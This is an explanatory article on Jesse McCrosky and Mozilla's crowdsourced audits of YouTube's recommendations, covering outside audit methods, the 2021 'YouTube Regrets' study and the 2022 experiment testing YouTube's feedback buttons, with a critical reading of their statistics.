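# Jesse McCrosky on crowdsourced, independent auditing of recommender algorithms

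## Jesse McCrosky and the ways outsiders can audit a recommender system

Jesse McCrosky is a data scientist who co-wrote two studies of YouTube's recommendations for Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Both were outside audits, in which people who do not run a platform test what its software shows to users. The studies relied on data donation, in which people knowingly give researchers records of what a platform showed them or what they did on it. More than 20,000 volunteers contributed to each study through RegretsReporter, an open-source browser extension that Mozilla built for the purpose.

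Jesse McCrosky began working with data and statistics in 2009, and his employers and clients have included Statistics Canada, Google and Mozilla, according to his profile on the website of Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy. He was a principal data scientist at Thoughtworks and its head of sustainability and social change for Finland, and the site now lists him as an alumnus. Thoughtworks also took part in the second YouTube study, which it described as a randomised controlled experiment supported by a machine-learning model.

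The first of the two reports, Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), is about videos that volunteers wished they had not seen. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, credit it to McCrosky and Brandi Geurkink. The second, *Does This Button Work?* (2022), by Becca Ricks and McCrosky, tested whether YouTube's feedback buttons keep unwanted videos away. McCrosky's Mozilla author page, *Jesse McCrosky*, lists one more report, *AI Transparency in Practice* (March 2023), a project led by Ramak Molavi Vasse'i. He has also written for DataEthics.eu, according to that site's *Investigation Shows That YouTube's User Controls are Ineffective*.

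After 2023 his published work turned towards generative AI. In a post of 12 March 2024, *Navigating the Information Ecosystem in the Age of Generative AI*, McCrosky discussed software meant to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text. He wrote that a detector which correctly identifies 99% of human-written essays would still falsely accuse one honest student in a hundred, and he promised evaluations of such tools. Mozilla followed up with *Who Wrote That?*, a test of a detector called Binoculars. Its developers had reported that it wrongly flagged human writing in 0.01% of cases, but Mozilla got about 0.7% on a different collection of texts. A profile from the European research network AI4Media, titled *Principal Researcher, Open Source Research and Investigations, Mozilla Foundation*, gives that as his job and adds election research and advice on technology policy to his topics. The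 profile is undated, so he may no longer hold the post.

### What a recommender system takes in and puts out

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos or posts to show each user. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires large platforms to assess risks, undergo audits and give data to vetted researchers, defines the term more broadly. Its definition covers any fully or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest information or to set its order and prominence. Meßmer and Degeling note that this includes search results.

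YouTube has not published the technical details of its system. Lahsaini, Lechiakh and Maurer (2024), in *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media*, think it probably works in two stages, first picking candidate videos from the whole catalogue using a person's history and context, then ranking them by each video's features and other factors. The user sees the ranked list on the homepage or beside the video that is playing. Meßmer and Degeling warn against speaking of "the" algorithm, since YouTube's homepage, search, autoplay, sidebar and Shorts section are separate technical products. An auditor who finds a problem in the sidebar therefore learns little about the homepage.

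Small choices in a recommender system can have large effects. Facebook added emoji reactions to its like button in 2016 and for a time counted each one as five likes when ranking posts. Users could not see this weighting in their feeds. Critics blamed it for spreading misinformation and violent content, and Facebook eventually reversed it.

Personalisation makes it harder to audit a recommender system from outside. Two people who open YouTube at the same moment get different homepages, so there is no master list to inspect, and only YouTube can hold a record of what everyone was shown. Mozilla wrote in 2019 that any harm therefore "happens in private". AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* explains that nobody can run exactly the same experiment twice, because past activity affects the next recommendation. Once a person has pressed a button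 to reject a video, for example, the press is part of their history, and they cannot find out what YouTube would have shown them otherwise.

### Five ways to look in from outside

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether YouTube keeps showing vaccine-sceptic videos to people who do not want them. Popular Science's *Clicking 'dislike' on YouTube probably doesn't do much to customize your feed* used a similar case to explain the 2022 study. In its example, someone clicks "Not interested" on an anti-vaccine video. A cat video would then be a good recommendation, and more anti-vaccine videos would be bad ones. No method open to outsiders can fully answer the researcher's question, because that would require knowing what YouTube showed each person, whether the person wanted it, what would have appeared without the click, and how common the experience is across YouTube's whole audience.

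The cheapest method is to ask people. A survey can establish that someone dislikes vaccine-sceptic videos and has tried to get rid of them, which is very hard to tell from viewing records alone. But people's memories are unreliable. Someone who was angered by three such videos in a week may remember seeing many more, while someone else may have scrolled past thirty without noticing. Respondents also can't report what their homepage would have looked like if they hadn't pressed a button to get rid of the videos. Mozilla's earliest evidence came from self-reports like these. It later wrote that many of the stories people sent in during 2019 suggested that unwanted videos kept coming after users had followed YouTube's own steps for avoiding them.

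A platform's data interface, or API, lets a program request information in bulk. The researcher could use it to collect videos about vaccines, with their view counts and descriptions, and to see which videos YouTube treats as related. But Lahsaini and colleagues decided against using YouTube's API in their audit because its suggestions are based on the similarity between videos and the engagement of all users, and are not personalised. The API might therefore reveal a cluster of vaccine-sceptic videos that lead to one another, but not whether YouTube recommends any of them to a person who has already rejected such videos. Platforms also decide who gets access. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) describes how major social media companies closed the free interfaces on which a decade of research had depended. Drawing on a survey, and on interviews with 19 researchers, it also reports significant problems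 with the access programmes that the DSA was supposed to bring.

Scraping doesn't require the platform's cooperation. A program repeatedly loads a site's pages and saves their contents, so a researcher can record the search results for "vaccine side effects" every day and note which videos disappear. But the program records what YouTube shows a new visitor. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) reports that the homepage offered no recommendations until the visitor had watched a video. Scraping can also break a platform's terms of service, and in 2021 Mozilla asked lawmakers for legal protection for researchers who do it. The DSA now allows some researchers to collect publicly available data, although Verfassungsblog's *Using the DSA to Study Platforms* (2025) explains that it does not protect others.

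In a sock-puppet audit, researchers create automated accounts that imitate users, so they can get personalised results without involving real people. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, each puppet started with a fresh browser profile, watched one sports video to prompt recommendations, visited news articles from a chosen political or misinformation category, and then returned to YouTube's homepage to collect what appeared. The researchers ran the audit in Chrome with its default settings and again in Brave, which blocks tracking, to compare the two.

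The method suits the vaccine question well in one respect, because it allows a comparison that a single human user can't make. Two accounts could watch the same vaccine-sceptic videos in the same order, and then only one would press "Not interested". Over enough pairs of accounts, any lasting difference between their homepages would be the effect of the button.

One weakness of sock-puppet audits is that researchers have to invent the accounts' viewing habits. Lahsaini and colleagues studied abortion videos with six profiles. They gave four of these a viewing history of between 70 and 130 videos, on themes such as radical feminism or conspiracy theories, and gave the other two no history. The bots then watched only videos with "abortion" in the title, for an average of ten seconds each, and never watched the same one twice. Across 11,174 different videos, the profile's history made no substantial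 difference to the type of video that YouTube recommended. It is unclear how far this result applies to people, few of whom watch ten seconds of one abortion video after another. A bot can also press "Not interested", but it has no preferences, so no video is actually unwanted.

A crowdsourced audit tests a platform from outside with data from many real users, who usually install an extension that records what appears in their browser. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension that Ricks and McCrosky used logged every recommendation with its time, video ID and place on the homepage or in the sidebar, along with every use of a button to reject a video. For the vaccine question, these records are the closest an outsider can get to direct evidence, because they show what YouTube recommended after a person rejected a video.

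Other teams have collected more data from participants or recruited them more selectively. The extension in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022) collected browsing and account histories from the year before installation, then checked for updates every two weeks. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), an audit of election misinformation, captured YouTube in each participant's normal window and in an incognito window at the same time, which directly shows what personalisation changes. Its participants had to be adults in the United States who watched mainly in English, had used YouTube for news about the 2020 presidential election, and owned a computer with at least 8 gigabytes of memory.

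Conditions like these are the method's main drawback, since the people who join are never a cross-section of YouTube's audience. RegretsReporter ran only in Firefox and Chrome on desktop computers, with an interface only in English, according to a copy of Mozilla's description kept by GNUzilla. The data could not include someone who saw vaccine-sceptic videos only on a phone.

Lahsaini and colleagues raise a different objection, that audits of real user activity cannot clearly separate the algorithm's effect from everything else that shapes what people watch. Someone who keeps getting vaccine-sceptic videos may also keep clicking on them. The objection is sound for studies that only record behaviour, and the 2021 report includes the same caveat about its own results. It is much weaker when researchers randomly assign volunteers to different conditions, as they did in the 2022 study.

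### How Mozilla came to build an extension

Mozilla first sought YouTube's cooperation, writing to the company in August 2019 to urge it to work openly with independent researchers. The two sides met about a month later. By Mozilla's account, YouTube acknowledged the problem and said it was removing videos that broke its rules and recommending less "borderline content", its term for videos that come close to breaking them. Mozilla wanted evidence that these measures worked, so on 14 October it published a list of requests. These included figures on how often YouTube recommends a given video and how many views those recommendations produce, an archive of past videos, and looser limits on the API. Mozilla also asked for research accounts whose viewing histories researchers could fill in themselves, in effect sock puppet accounts approved by YouTube.

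Meanwhile Mozilla had been collecting stories from the public. According to the timeline on Mozilla's *YouTube* page, it launched the campaign on 10 September 2019 and published the results on 15 October. There were 28 stories, and Mozilla had given no guidance on what they should be about. One parent wrote that a ten-year-old girl had searched for dance videos, ended up with videos promoting extreme dieting, and was now restricting what she ate and drank. Such accounts can show that something happened to someone but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many other children searched for dance videos and found them.

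YouTube did not release the data, so Mozilla built RegretsReporter to collect its own. Ricks and McCrosky credit Geurkink with leading the extension's development and design. A test group began using it on 22 July 2020, and the general release followed in September. That month, *Mozilla is Crowdsourcing Research into (Harmful) YouTube Recommendations* (Boyd, 2020) presented it as a way for users to act on harmful recommendations before the American election. In response, a YouTube spokesperson told The Verge that it was hard to draw broad conclusions from anecdotes, and TechSpot repeated the remarks.

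That was a fair criticism of the 28 stories, but less fair to the extension, which also counted how many videos each volunteer watched, so the reports could be compared with total viewing. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) goes further and argues that pooling the reports made it impossible to dismiss them as one-off anomalies. This seems right as a claim that the problem exists, but the volunteers had chosen to install a tool for reporting regrets, so their experience may not be typical.

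In their 2021 report, McCrosky and his co-authors argue that independent researchers must be able to audit YouTube's recommender system, because outsiders can hardly verify the company's claims about its own progress. Until researchers have that access, users can donate records of what they see. Mozilla calls the tools that collect these records the best option available but "not substitutes for meaningful transparency", and says it should not have had to build one.

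## The 2020–2021 study: volunteers report the YouTube videos they regret

The first version of RegretsReporter put an icon in the browser's toolbar, which volunteers clicked while on the page of a video they wished they had not seen. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined, so volunteers decided for themselves what to report. Clicking the icon opened a form where they could pick a category, rate the severity and write a comment. Mozilla received these answers with the video's title, description, view count and link, and a record of how the volunteer had reached it, such as through a search or a recommendation.

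Volunteers could also send a trail of the YouTube pages they had visited on the way to the video, limited to the last five pages and the five hours before the report. Mozilla worked out each volunteer's country from their IP address.

The extension also counted the videos each volunteer watched, without recording which ones or exactly when. Mozilla needed this count to calculate regret rates, the number of videos reported as regretted per 10,000 watched. Mozilla therefore called volunteers who reported nothing "an important part of our study". Suppose one volunteer watches 1,000 videos and reports four, while another watches 3,000 and reports none. The first volunteer's data alone would give a rate of 40 per 10,000, but including both volunteers gives a rate of 10.

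The extension had 37,380 users in 190 countries, but only 1,662 of them (4.4%) filed a report. Between July 2020 and May 2021, they sent 3,362 reports from 91 countries. Mozilla does not give the total number of videos watched, but the rates it reports imply roughly two to three million, or fewer than a hundred per user.

### What the volunteers reported

A working group of experts spent three months watching reported videos and building a framework for classifying them. They based it on YouTube's Community Guidelines, the rules on what may appear on the site. In June 2021, 41 research assistants at the University of Exeter applied the framework to 1,141 of the reports, about a third of the total. They judged whether each video should be on YouTube, whether YouTube should recommend it, and which rule it might break.

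The assistants judged 12.2% of the videos unfit to host or unfit to recommend, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 14.2%. One was a sexualised parody of *Toy Story*, and another spread an unfounded claim of voter fraud involving the congresswoman Ilhan Omar. *YouTube Pişmanlıkları*, a Turkish translation of the report (Geurkink and McCrosky, 2023), breaks these videos down by category. Misinformation on subjects other than Covid-19 made up 20%, violent or graphic content 14.6%, and Covid-19 misinformation and hate speech 12.3% each. The percentages fit a total of about 130 videos, so the smallest categories, at 0.8%, contain one video each.

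Mozilla calls these judgements subjective impressions, and the assistants were not experts in misinformation or illegal content. Mozilla also does not explain how it chose the 1,141 reports, and the confidence interval is valid for all 3,362 only if the choice was random.

The assistants found nothing wrong with the other 88% or so of the videos, so most of the regrets were about videos that didn't seem to break YouTube's rules. Some volunteers wrote that they were tired of recommendations that had nothing to do with their interests or went against their beliefs. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched. If the 12.2% share also holds for recommended videos, the assistants would have objected to about 1.7 in 10,000. That can still add up to many views on a site where people watch a billion hours of video a day.

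YouTube's own removals are firmer evidence of rule-breaking. By 1 June 2021, 189 of the recommended videos that volunteers had reported were no longer on the site. They made up about 9% of the recommended regrets and had 160 million views in total when they were reported. YouTube had removed several for breaking its Community Guidelines, so it had recommended videos that its own rules forbid. The 189 figure overstates how often this happened, because it includes copyright cases and videos that their uploaders deleted or made private. YouTube gave no reason in nearly 40% of cases.

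Reported videos had also gained views faster than the other videos in the volunteers' trails. The data do not support the idea that misinformation travels faster than facts, although Hackett (2021) took this finding as support for it in *YouTube video recommendations stir regrets, Mozilla finds*, published in Fortune. Misinformation of all kinds made up about a third of the videos judged unfit, and so only about 4% of the videos the assistants assessed.

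### Recommendations compared with searches

The study's best-known finding is that 71% of the regret reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. According to Tubefilter, the journalist Casey Newton objected that recommendations account for most YouTube watch time, so they should account for most of the regrets too. Mozilla itself cites a YouTube executive's 2018 statement that at least 70% of watch time came from recommendations.

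Newton is right that the 71% means little by itself. If volunteers watched 7,000 recommended videos and 3,000 they had searched for, and regretted both kinds equally often, 70% of the regrets would come from recommendations. At the rates Mozilla found, the share would be 77%. Most of the figure reflects how many recommended videos people watch, whatever their quality.

The case against recommendations therefore depends on the regret rates, which adjust for the amount of viewing. The table shows them alongside two of Mozilla's other comparisons. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which Mozilla published only for the countries.

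| What Mozilla compared | Higher figure | Lower figure | Gap calculated from these figures | Gap stated by Mozilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrets per 10,000 videos watched: recommended and searched for | 13.9 | 9.6 | 45% | 40% |
| Regrets per 10,000 videos watched: non-English and English-speaking countries | 17.5 (16.8–18.3) | 11.0 (10.4–11.7) | 59% | 60% |
| Median views per day: reported videos and others in the trails | 5,794 | 3,312 | 75% | 70% |

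Mozilla seems to have rounded its percentages to the nearest ten. Going from 9.6 to 13.9 is an increase of 44.8%, which rounds to 40%, and the other two rows fit the same pattern. The headline figure is therefore slightly lower than the difference in the data.

It is harder to say what caused the difference. Hackett found it unsurprising that people were less likely to regret videos they had searched for. Someone who searches for a song by name knows what they want and can usually recognise it in the results. Recommendations offer people videos they did not ask for, so even a very good recommender system might produce more regrets than search. YouTube's software also ranks the search results, so Mozilla was comparing two automated systems. The comparison cannot show how often people would regret videos on a YouTube without recommendations.

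The volunteers may also have been more likely to report a video if YouTube had recommended it. Mozilla had promoted the extension as a way to act on harmful recommendations, so people who found something unpleasant through their own search might have thought Mozilla was not interested in it. This could account for some of the gap, but there is no way to tell from the data how much.

The Chrome extension also failed at first to register searches by people who were signed in to YouTube, according to Mozilla's *RegretsReporter version history*. Mozilla fixed this on 25 September 2020, nine days after releasing version 1.0.0. The fault affected only the start of an eleven-month study, so it probably matters less than the difference between searching and browsing.

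Mozilla used the trails to argue that many of the regretted recommendations were not prompted by what volunteers had been watching. In 43.3% of reports that included a trail, the research assistants found the recommendation completely unrelated to the earlier videos. One volunteer was watching an Art Garfunkel music video when YouTube recommended a video attacking the moderator of a Trump debate. But a trail covers five hours at most, so a recommendation that looks unrelated may have been based on something the volunteer watched the week before. Mozilla also received trails only with reports, so it could not check how often recommendations that volunteers didn't regret were just as unrelated.

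### Differences between countries

The regret rate was 17.5 per 10,000 in countries where English is not the main language and 11.0 where it is. Brazil, Germany and France had the highest rates, at over 20. Among the videos that the assistants judged unfit, 36% of those not in English were about the pandemic, compared with 14% of those in English.

Mozilla suggests that YouTube polices videos in languages other than English less well. The software that detects rule-breaking must be trained separately for each language, and YouTube introduced its measures against borderline content first in the United States and other English-speaking countries. This explanation is plausible. The gap is larger than the one between recommendations and searches.

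The comparison is by country, though, rather than by language, so an American living in Berlin who watches only English videos counts towards the German rate. Mozilla acknowledges that cultural differences in reporting or internet use could also explain the result. Recruitment might matter too, since Brazilians who install a tool from an American non-profit may differ from their compatriots in ways that American volunteers do not.

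### How the counting rules affect the rates

Mozilla stopped counting a volunteer's viewing 56 days after their last report, or 56 days after they installed the extension if they had never filed one. If the person later filed a report, Mozilla restored all of their viewing. Someone who watched ten videos a day for 250 days and never reported one would add 560 videos to the total instead of 2,500. Because the rule removes viewing but not regrets, it can only raise the rates.

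Mozilla did not want to count people who had stopped using the extension as having nothing to regret. It chose 56 days because 91% of the volunteers who filed a report did so within that time after installing the extension. Some rule like this is sensible, but it means the absolute rates depend partly on the cut-off, and Mozilla does not show what they would be with a longer one. The comparison between recommendations and searches should be less affected, because the rule reduces the viewing count for both.

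Mozilla also excluded two volunteers who had filed 231 and 109 reports, because it judged that their data would make the results less representative. The next most active volunteer had filed 65. The confidence intervals for the two groups of countries are about as wide as they would be if every report were independent. But some of the remaining volunteers also filed many reports, and reports from the same person are not independent, so the true uncertainty is greater. Even if the intervals were twice as wide, they would not overlap. The main doubts about the study concern who took part and what they chose to report.

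McCrosky and his co-authors acknowledge both problems. The volunteers were "a particular group of people" whose experience may not match that of other users, and many factors could affect whether someone reports a video. Volunteers also had different ideas of regret. The study only observed people, so it could not show why YouTube had recommended any particular video. The team could answer five of its original eight research questions. One it could not answer was whether people report more or less often after their first report, which would have helped in judging the 56-day rule.

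To protect privacy, Mozilla's extension did not record which videos people watched, so nobody can count the hateful or misleading ones that volunteers saw but did not report. These unreported videos could make the regret rate too low, although recruiting people worried about YouTube probably pushed it up.

### YouTube's response

YouTube questioned how Mozilla defined "regrettable" and complained that it could not check the findings without the full data set, according to The Next Web's *YouTube recommends videos that violate the platform's own policies, study finds* (2021). It said it had made more than 30 changes over the past year to reduce harmful recommendations, and that borderline content from recommendations now made up "significantly below 1%" of what people watched. Tubefilter reported that YouTube also told CNET its own surveys showed users were satisfied.

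The 1% figure is consistent with Mozilla's results. A regret rate of 13.9 per 10,000 is 0.14%, which is also far below 1%. It is also lower than YouTube's estimate at the time of how often people viewed videos that broke its rules. The two organisations also measured different things. YouTube counted videos that met its unpublished definition of borderline content, while Mozilla counted videos that people wished they had not seen.

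The complaint about the data was reasonable. Mozilla had published its analysis code, but outsiders also need the data to check a result. Mozilla's project page, *RegretsReporter*, now offers a dataset for research.

### What a browser extension misses

Like any desktop browser extension, RegretsReporter collected nothing from YouTube's phone and television apps, which people may well use differently. Someone watching on a television, for example, may let recommended videos play one after another without choosing any of them, and the study cannot show whether such viewers regret more or fewer videos.

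An extension also depends on the layout of a website that somebody else controls. On 24 June 2021, more than three weeks after the study's cut-off date, Mozilla released what it called critical updates to restore RegretsReporter's basic functions after changes on YouTube. Mozilla did not record when the functions failed, so some reports from the last weeks of the study may be missing. Mozilla had to adapt the second version twice in early 2022, first to a new way of playing videos within the page and then to YouTube's Shorts pages.

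In November 2021 Mozilla replaced the version volunteers used in this study with one built around a "Stop Recommending" button, and it has not updated the extension since December 2022. Mozilla's *RegretsReporter* listing in the Firefox store still offers it for download, but it does not appear to work properly. In BrowserTotal's *Bewertungen für RegretsReporter*, one user complained in June 2026 that the button appears only on videos they have already saved, and another calls the extension broken. The Chrome version may have stopped working altogether. According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, Chrome disabled all extensions in an older format in July 2025, and Google set 31 August 2026 for removing the last of them from its store. It is unclear whether RegretsReporter used that format.

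### Later data-donation projects

Researchers can get around these problems by asking people to share a copy of their account data. EU data protection law gives users the right to obtain the personal data that a platform holds about them. *Fulfilling data access obligations* (Hase, Ausloos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed twelve projects that worked this way, seven of them involving YouTube. Tools on the participant's device can extract the relevant data and anonymise it before researchers receive it.

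An exported watch history can include viewing on phones and televisions, as long as the person was signed in, and it does not break when YouTube redesigns a page. It can also reach back to before the person joined the study, when they had no reason to change their behaviour. But it leaves out the recommendations they ignored, and researchers still have to ask whether they regretted what they watched.

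The files also have problems. Hase and colleagues identified 14 obstacles, most of which they blame on platforms failing to follow the law. In all twelve projects, the platforms did not make clear whether the files were complete. YouTube lets people watch in its app but makes them use a browser to request their data. Such obstacles cause participants to drop out. This creates another selection problem, because the people who persist are probably more patient or better with computers.

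*EmoTrack* (2026), which presents an app that helps people reflect on what they do online, found the same difficulty on a small scale. The app's users had to download their YouTube history through Google's export service and choose the right file format, and some needed a step-by-step guide to do so. Unless they edited the file, they let the app's developer read everything they had watched since opening the account, which was much more than RegretsReporter's volunteers were asked to share.

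Researchers can also choose the participants. The 2023 audit of election misinformation accepted only people who met conditions on age, language and viewing habits. Recruiting and paying a panel can bring in people who have no complaint about YouTube and would never have heard of Mozilla's campaign. Participants still select themselves, because they must agree to share their data, and they may behave differently once they have agreed. *Exposed* (2025), a study of online tracking that recorded participants' browsing automatically, treats its estimates as lower bounds partly for this reason. In a study of regret, participants might avoid videos they would be embarrassed to have watched.

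Exporting might be easier if people could sign in with their Google account and let an app fetch their history directly. *EmoTrack* proposes this as its next step, but it would need approval from Google, which owns YouTube.

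## The 2021–2022 experiment: do YouTube's feedback buttons work?

The first study recorded which videos people regretted, but it could not show whether they could have stopped YouTube from recommending similar ones. A YouTube help page lists "several ways to influence these recommendations", including removing videos from the watch history (quoted in Lodewick, 2022, *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ button doesn’t stop you from seeing videos you don’t want*). Ricks and McCrosky tested that control and three others: "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" and "Dislike". YouTube did not explicitly recommend "Dislike" for this purpose, but Mozilla thought it was reasonable for users to try it.

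### One button, six groups

The new version of RegretsReporter put a "Stop Recommending" button on every recommendation and every video player. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups, with equal probability. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of the four signals. In the placebo group, it sent nothing. The sixth group had no extra button and could use only YouTube's own controls. For people who installed the extension but did not join the research, the button sent a "Dislike" and Mozilla collected no data.

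Mozilla compared the design to a medical trial. A user who rejects a video cannot see what YouTube would have recommended otherwise, but Mozilla could estimate this from the placebo group. Its members also rejected videos they did not want, but YouTube did not receive their feedback. Mozilla assigned users to groups at random, so the groups should have had similar tastes and viewing habits on average. If the "Dislike" group received fewer unwanted videos than the placebo group, the "Dislike" signal was probably the reason.

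A platform can run such experiments whenever it likes because it controls the recommender system. Mozilla controlled only a button, but it could use that button to vary the feedback YouTube received without YouTube's cooperation.

### How Mozilla judged similarity

Between 2 December 2021 and 26 June 2022, 22,838 people joined the experiment. Mozilla removed 116 who behaved like bots, scripts or very unusual people, which left 22,722. YouTube recommended almost 568 million videos to them, an average of about 25,000 each. Only 6,147 people, roughly a third of those who had the button, rejected any videos, and they rejected 30,314 in total.

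Mozilla then paired each rejected video with each video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. The bad recommendation rate is the share of pairs in which the two videos are too similar. Mozilla had enough information to analyse about 163 million pairs, an average of nearly 5,400 for each rejected video.

Twenty-four graduate students at the University of Exeter labelled 44,434 of the pairs by hand. They followed a written policy covering several kinds of similarity, such as the same subject, a similar opinion or the same type of undesirable content. They could open the videos, but often had only the titles, thumbnails and other details to judge by. If they all worked the planned 20 hours, they averaged about 40 seconds per pair. They judged 75% of the recommendations acceptable and 22% bad, and were unsure about the rest.

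For the other pairs, Mozilla used a machine-learning model, which Thoughtworks' *The RegretsReporter User Controls Study* describes. Language models compared the two videos' titles, descriptions and, where available, transcripts. A final layer combined these comparisons with whether the videos came from the same channel to estimate the probability that the pair was similar. The developers ran out of time to include thumbnails. They tested the model on a tenth of the labelled pairs, leaving out the unsure ones, and it was right 91% of the time.

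That is less impressive than it sounds, because bad recommendations were rare. The model estimated a bad recommendation rate of about 2.3% in the placebo group. A program that labeled every pair acceptable would therefore have been right on almost 98% of that group's recommendations without detecting any bad ones.

The errors also make it hard to compare groups. Suppose a model catches 91% of bad pairs but wrongly flags 9% of acceptable ones. Among 1,000 pairs, 23 of them bad, it would flag about 109, 88 of them wrongly. If a button reduced the bad pairs from 23 to 13, the model would still flag about 101, so a 43% reduction would look like one of less than 8%. Mozilla calibrated its model against the human labels, so the 2.3% should be closer to the truth than such raw counts. But Thoughtworks concluded that the model was not quite accurate enough to analyse the subtle differences in the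 study.

### How much each button helped

Ricks and McCrosky therefore compared the groups using only pairs that the research assistants had labelled. The assistants began with random pairs, but for most of the project they labelled pairs selected with an early version of the model to cover a wide range of probabilities. This gave them far more bad recommendations than a random sample would have. Ricks and McCrosky describe the pairs behind their results as "high-risk".

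The table shows the bad recommendation rates that Tubefilter (2022) reported and the reductions that Mozilla published. The last column applies those reductions to the model's baseline of 23 bad recommendations per 1,000, assuming that each button works equally well on high-risk pairs and on recommendations in general.

| What the button sent to YouTube | Bad recommendation rate, high-risk pairs | Reduction stated by Mozilla | Bad recommendations per 1,000, if the reduction applies to all |
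|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (placebo) | 39% | – | 23 |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% | 20 |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% | 20 |
| Removal from watch history | 28% | 29% | 16 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% | 13 |

The 39% figure for bad recommendations in the placebo group is a share of video pairs, though Tubefilter reported it as a share of participants. According to a footnote in Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the chapter with these results, the absolute rates do not represent all recommendations, so the figure doesn't mean that four in ten of YouTube's recommendations were unwanted.

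The average rejected video was followed by nearly 5,400 recommendations. Even at 23 in 1,000, the placebo group's rate, that means more than 120 similar videos. After "Don't recommend channel", the total was about 70. A few heavy users probably raise those averages a lot, and people do not look at everything on a page. Still, someone who was upset by a video could run into many more like it.

The footnote adds that the comparisons between groups remain valid. They probably do show which buttons worked better, but the method of choosing pairs may have made all the buttons look less effective than they were, because picking out risky pairs shrinks the difference between groups. For example, if the assistants checked all 23 bad recommendations out of 1,000 in the placebo group but only 36 of the 977 acceptable ones, 39% of the pairs they checked would be bad. If a button left only 10 bad recommendations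 in 1,000, and the assistants checked all of those and about 36 acceptable ones, the rate would be about 22%. These are the rates in the table, yet the true reduction would be 57%.

Mozilla describes its selection only in outline, so the real distortion could be larger or smaller. But the claim that even the best control prevents less than half of bad recommendations is less certain than it seems. On the same assumptions, the other three buttons would still prevent less than half.

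"Don't recommend channel" can also be judged more simply, without assessing similarity, by counting later recommendations from the rejected video's channel. These made up about 0.4% of recommendations in the placebo group and about 0.1% among people whose button sent "Don't recommend channel". The control therefore removed roughly three-quarters of them, though a user might expect it to remove them all. Some volunteers may have returned to the channel through a search, giving YouTube a reason to recommend it again. Mozilla could not rule this out but doubted that it explained every case.

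The button also worked best of the four when Mozilla looked only at pairs of videos from different channels. Either YouTube treats the click as a broader sign of dislike, or people who see less of one channel click on fewer videos of that kind, which changes their recommendations.

All the controls worked better on the homepage than in the sidebar beside a playing video. Mozilla suggests that YouTube gives people's feedback less weight in the sidebar because it has better clues there about what will hold their attention. The controls' effect did not fade noticeably over the months. Bad recommendations became rarer with time in every group, including the placebo group, perhaps because YouTube gradually drops interests that a person has stopped pursuing.

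### An easier button

Mozilla used the group without the extra button to test whether people would give more feedback if it took less effort. The extra button, "Stop Recommending", needs one click, while YouTube's own controls need at least two from a recommendation. Removing a video from the history also means finding it there first.

Volunteers with the button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for those without it. The difference was not statistically significant, because a few people gave very large amounts of feedback. When Mozilla excluded everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, the rates fell to 50 and 23, and the difference became significant.

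Excluding people by how much feedback they gave is awkward when feedback is the outcome being measured, because the button may have pushed some volunteers over the limit. That would tend to make the button's effect look smaller, though, and the ratio was about two to one with or without them. Volunteers with the button watched at least as many videos as the others, so there was no sign that it put people off YouTube.

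Both groups were unusually willing to give feedback. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), a study of unwanted recommendations, found that about 60% of users of the short-video platform Kuaishou reported fewer than one in 1,000 of the videos they had seen, and 96% reported fewer than one in 100. These figures are not directly comparable with Mozilla's, which also counted dislikes, but ordinary users may well ignore a button that Mozilla's volunteers chose to install.

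### Whether the effect is negligible

Mozilla describes the effect of the controls as "negligible" in the report's executive summary and "meager" in its overview of the report. Neither word suits "Don't recommend channel", because a 43% reduction is large by most standards and the drop in recommendations from the same channel is even larger. "Negligible" is more defensible for "Dislike" and "Not interested", which each removed about one bad recommendation in nine. The executive summary gives no figures for the individual buttons, so someone who reads only the summary won't learn how much they differ.

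Ricks and McCrosky have a stronger case for calling the controls inadequate, because YouTube still recommended most of the similar videos. But that judgment depends on what a click should do. In one of Mozilla's examples, a volunteer rejected a Fox News video in which Tucker Carlson accused Justin Trudeau of attacking human rights. YouTube later recommended another Carlson video, about transgender people. Someone tired of Carlson would call that a bad recommendation, but someone bored by Canadian politics might not. Volunteers couldn't use the button to explain what they objected to.

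Mozilla concedes that it is "not clear" that one click should suppress a whole topic, but it counts every similar recommendation as bad because, it argues, YouTube offers no other tools for avoiding unwanted videos. That standard is reasonable for judging whether YouTube gives users what they need, but harsh for judging how well a single click works.

Other examples are harder to excuse. One volunteer removed from their history a video about what happened to the bones of a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week. Over the following months, YouTube recommended dozens of videos with almost identical titles, about people who had eaten antacids, glowsticks or gas station sushi. It also recommended the cookie dough video again. Removing a video from the history may only make YouTube treat it as unwatched, which could explain why it came back, but few users would expect that.

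What volunteers watched after giving feedback can also affect their recommendations. Random assignment keeps this from distorting the comparison between groups much, but not every remaining recommendation was truly unwanted. If a volunteer rejected a video about guns and then watched three others, YouTube could reasonably recommend more. However, in the survey that accompanied the experiment, some people described watching "guilty pleasures" or clickbait that they did not want YouTube to recommend again. Ricks and McCrosky argue that YouTube should give people's stated wishes more weight than their viewing.

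Volunteers could also keep using YouTube's own buttons. If someone in the placebo group pressed "Stop Recommending" and then also chose YouTube's "Not interested", they had received the treatment, which would make the difference between the groups smaller.

### YouTube's reply

YouTube objected mainly to Mozilla's idea of similarity. According to The Hill's *Dislike button has little impact on YouTube recommendations*, spokeswoman Elena Hernandez said viewers could ask to avoid particular videos or channels, but not whole topics or speakers. She said filtering out topics or viewpoints could create echo chambers. She also said the report "doesn't take into account how our systems actually work" and that its sample was not representative, and she repeated YouTube's 2021 point about its satisfaction surveys.

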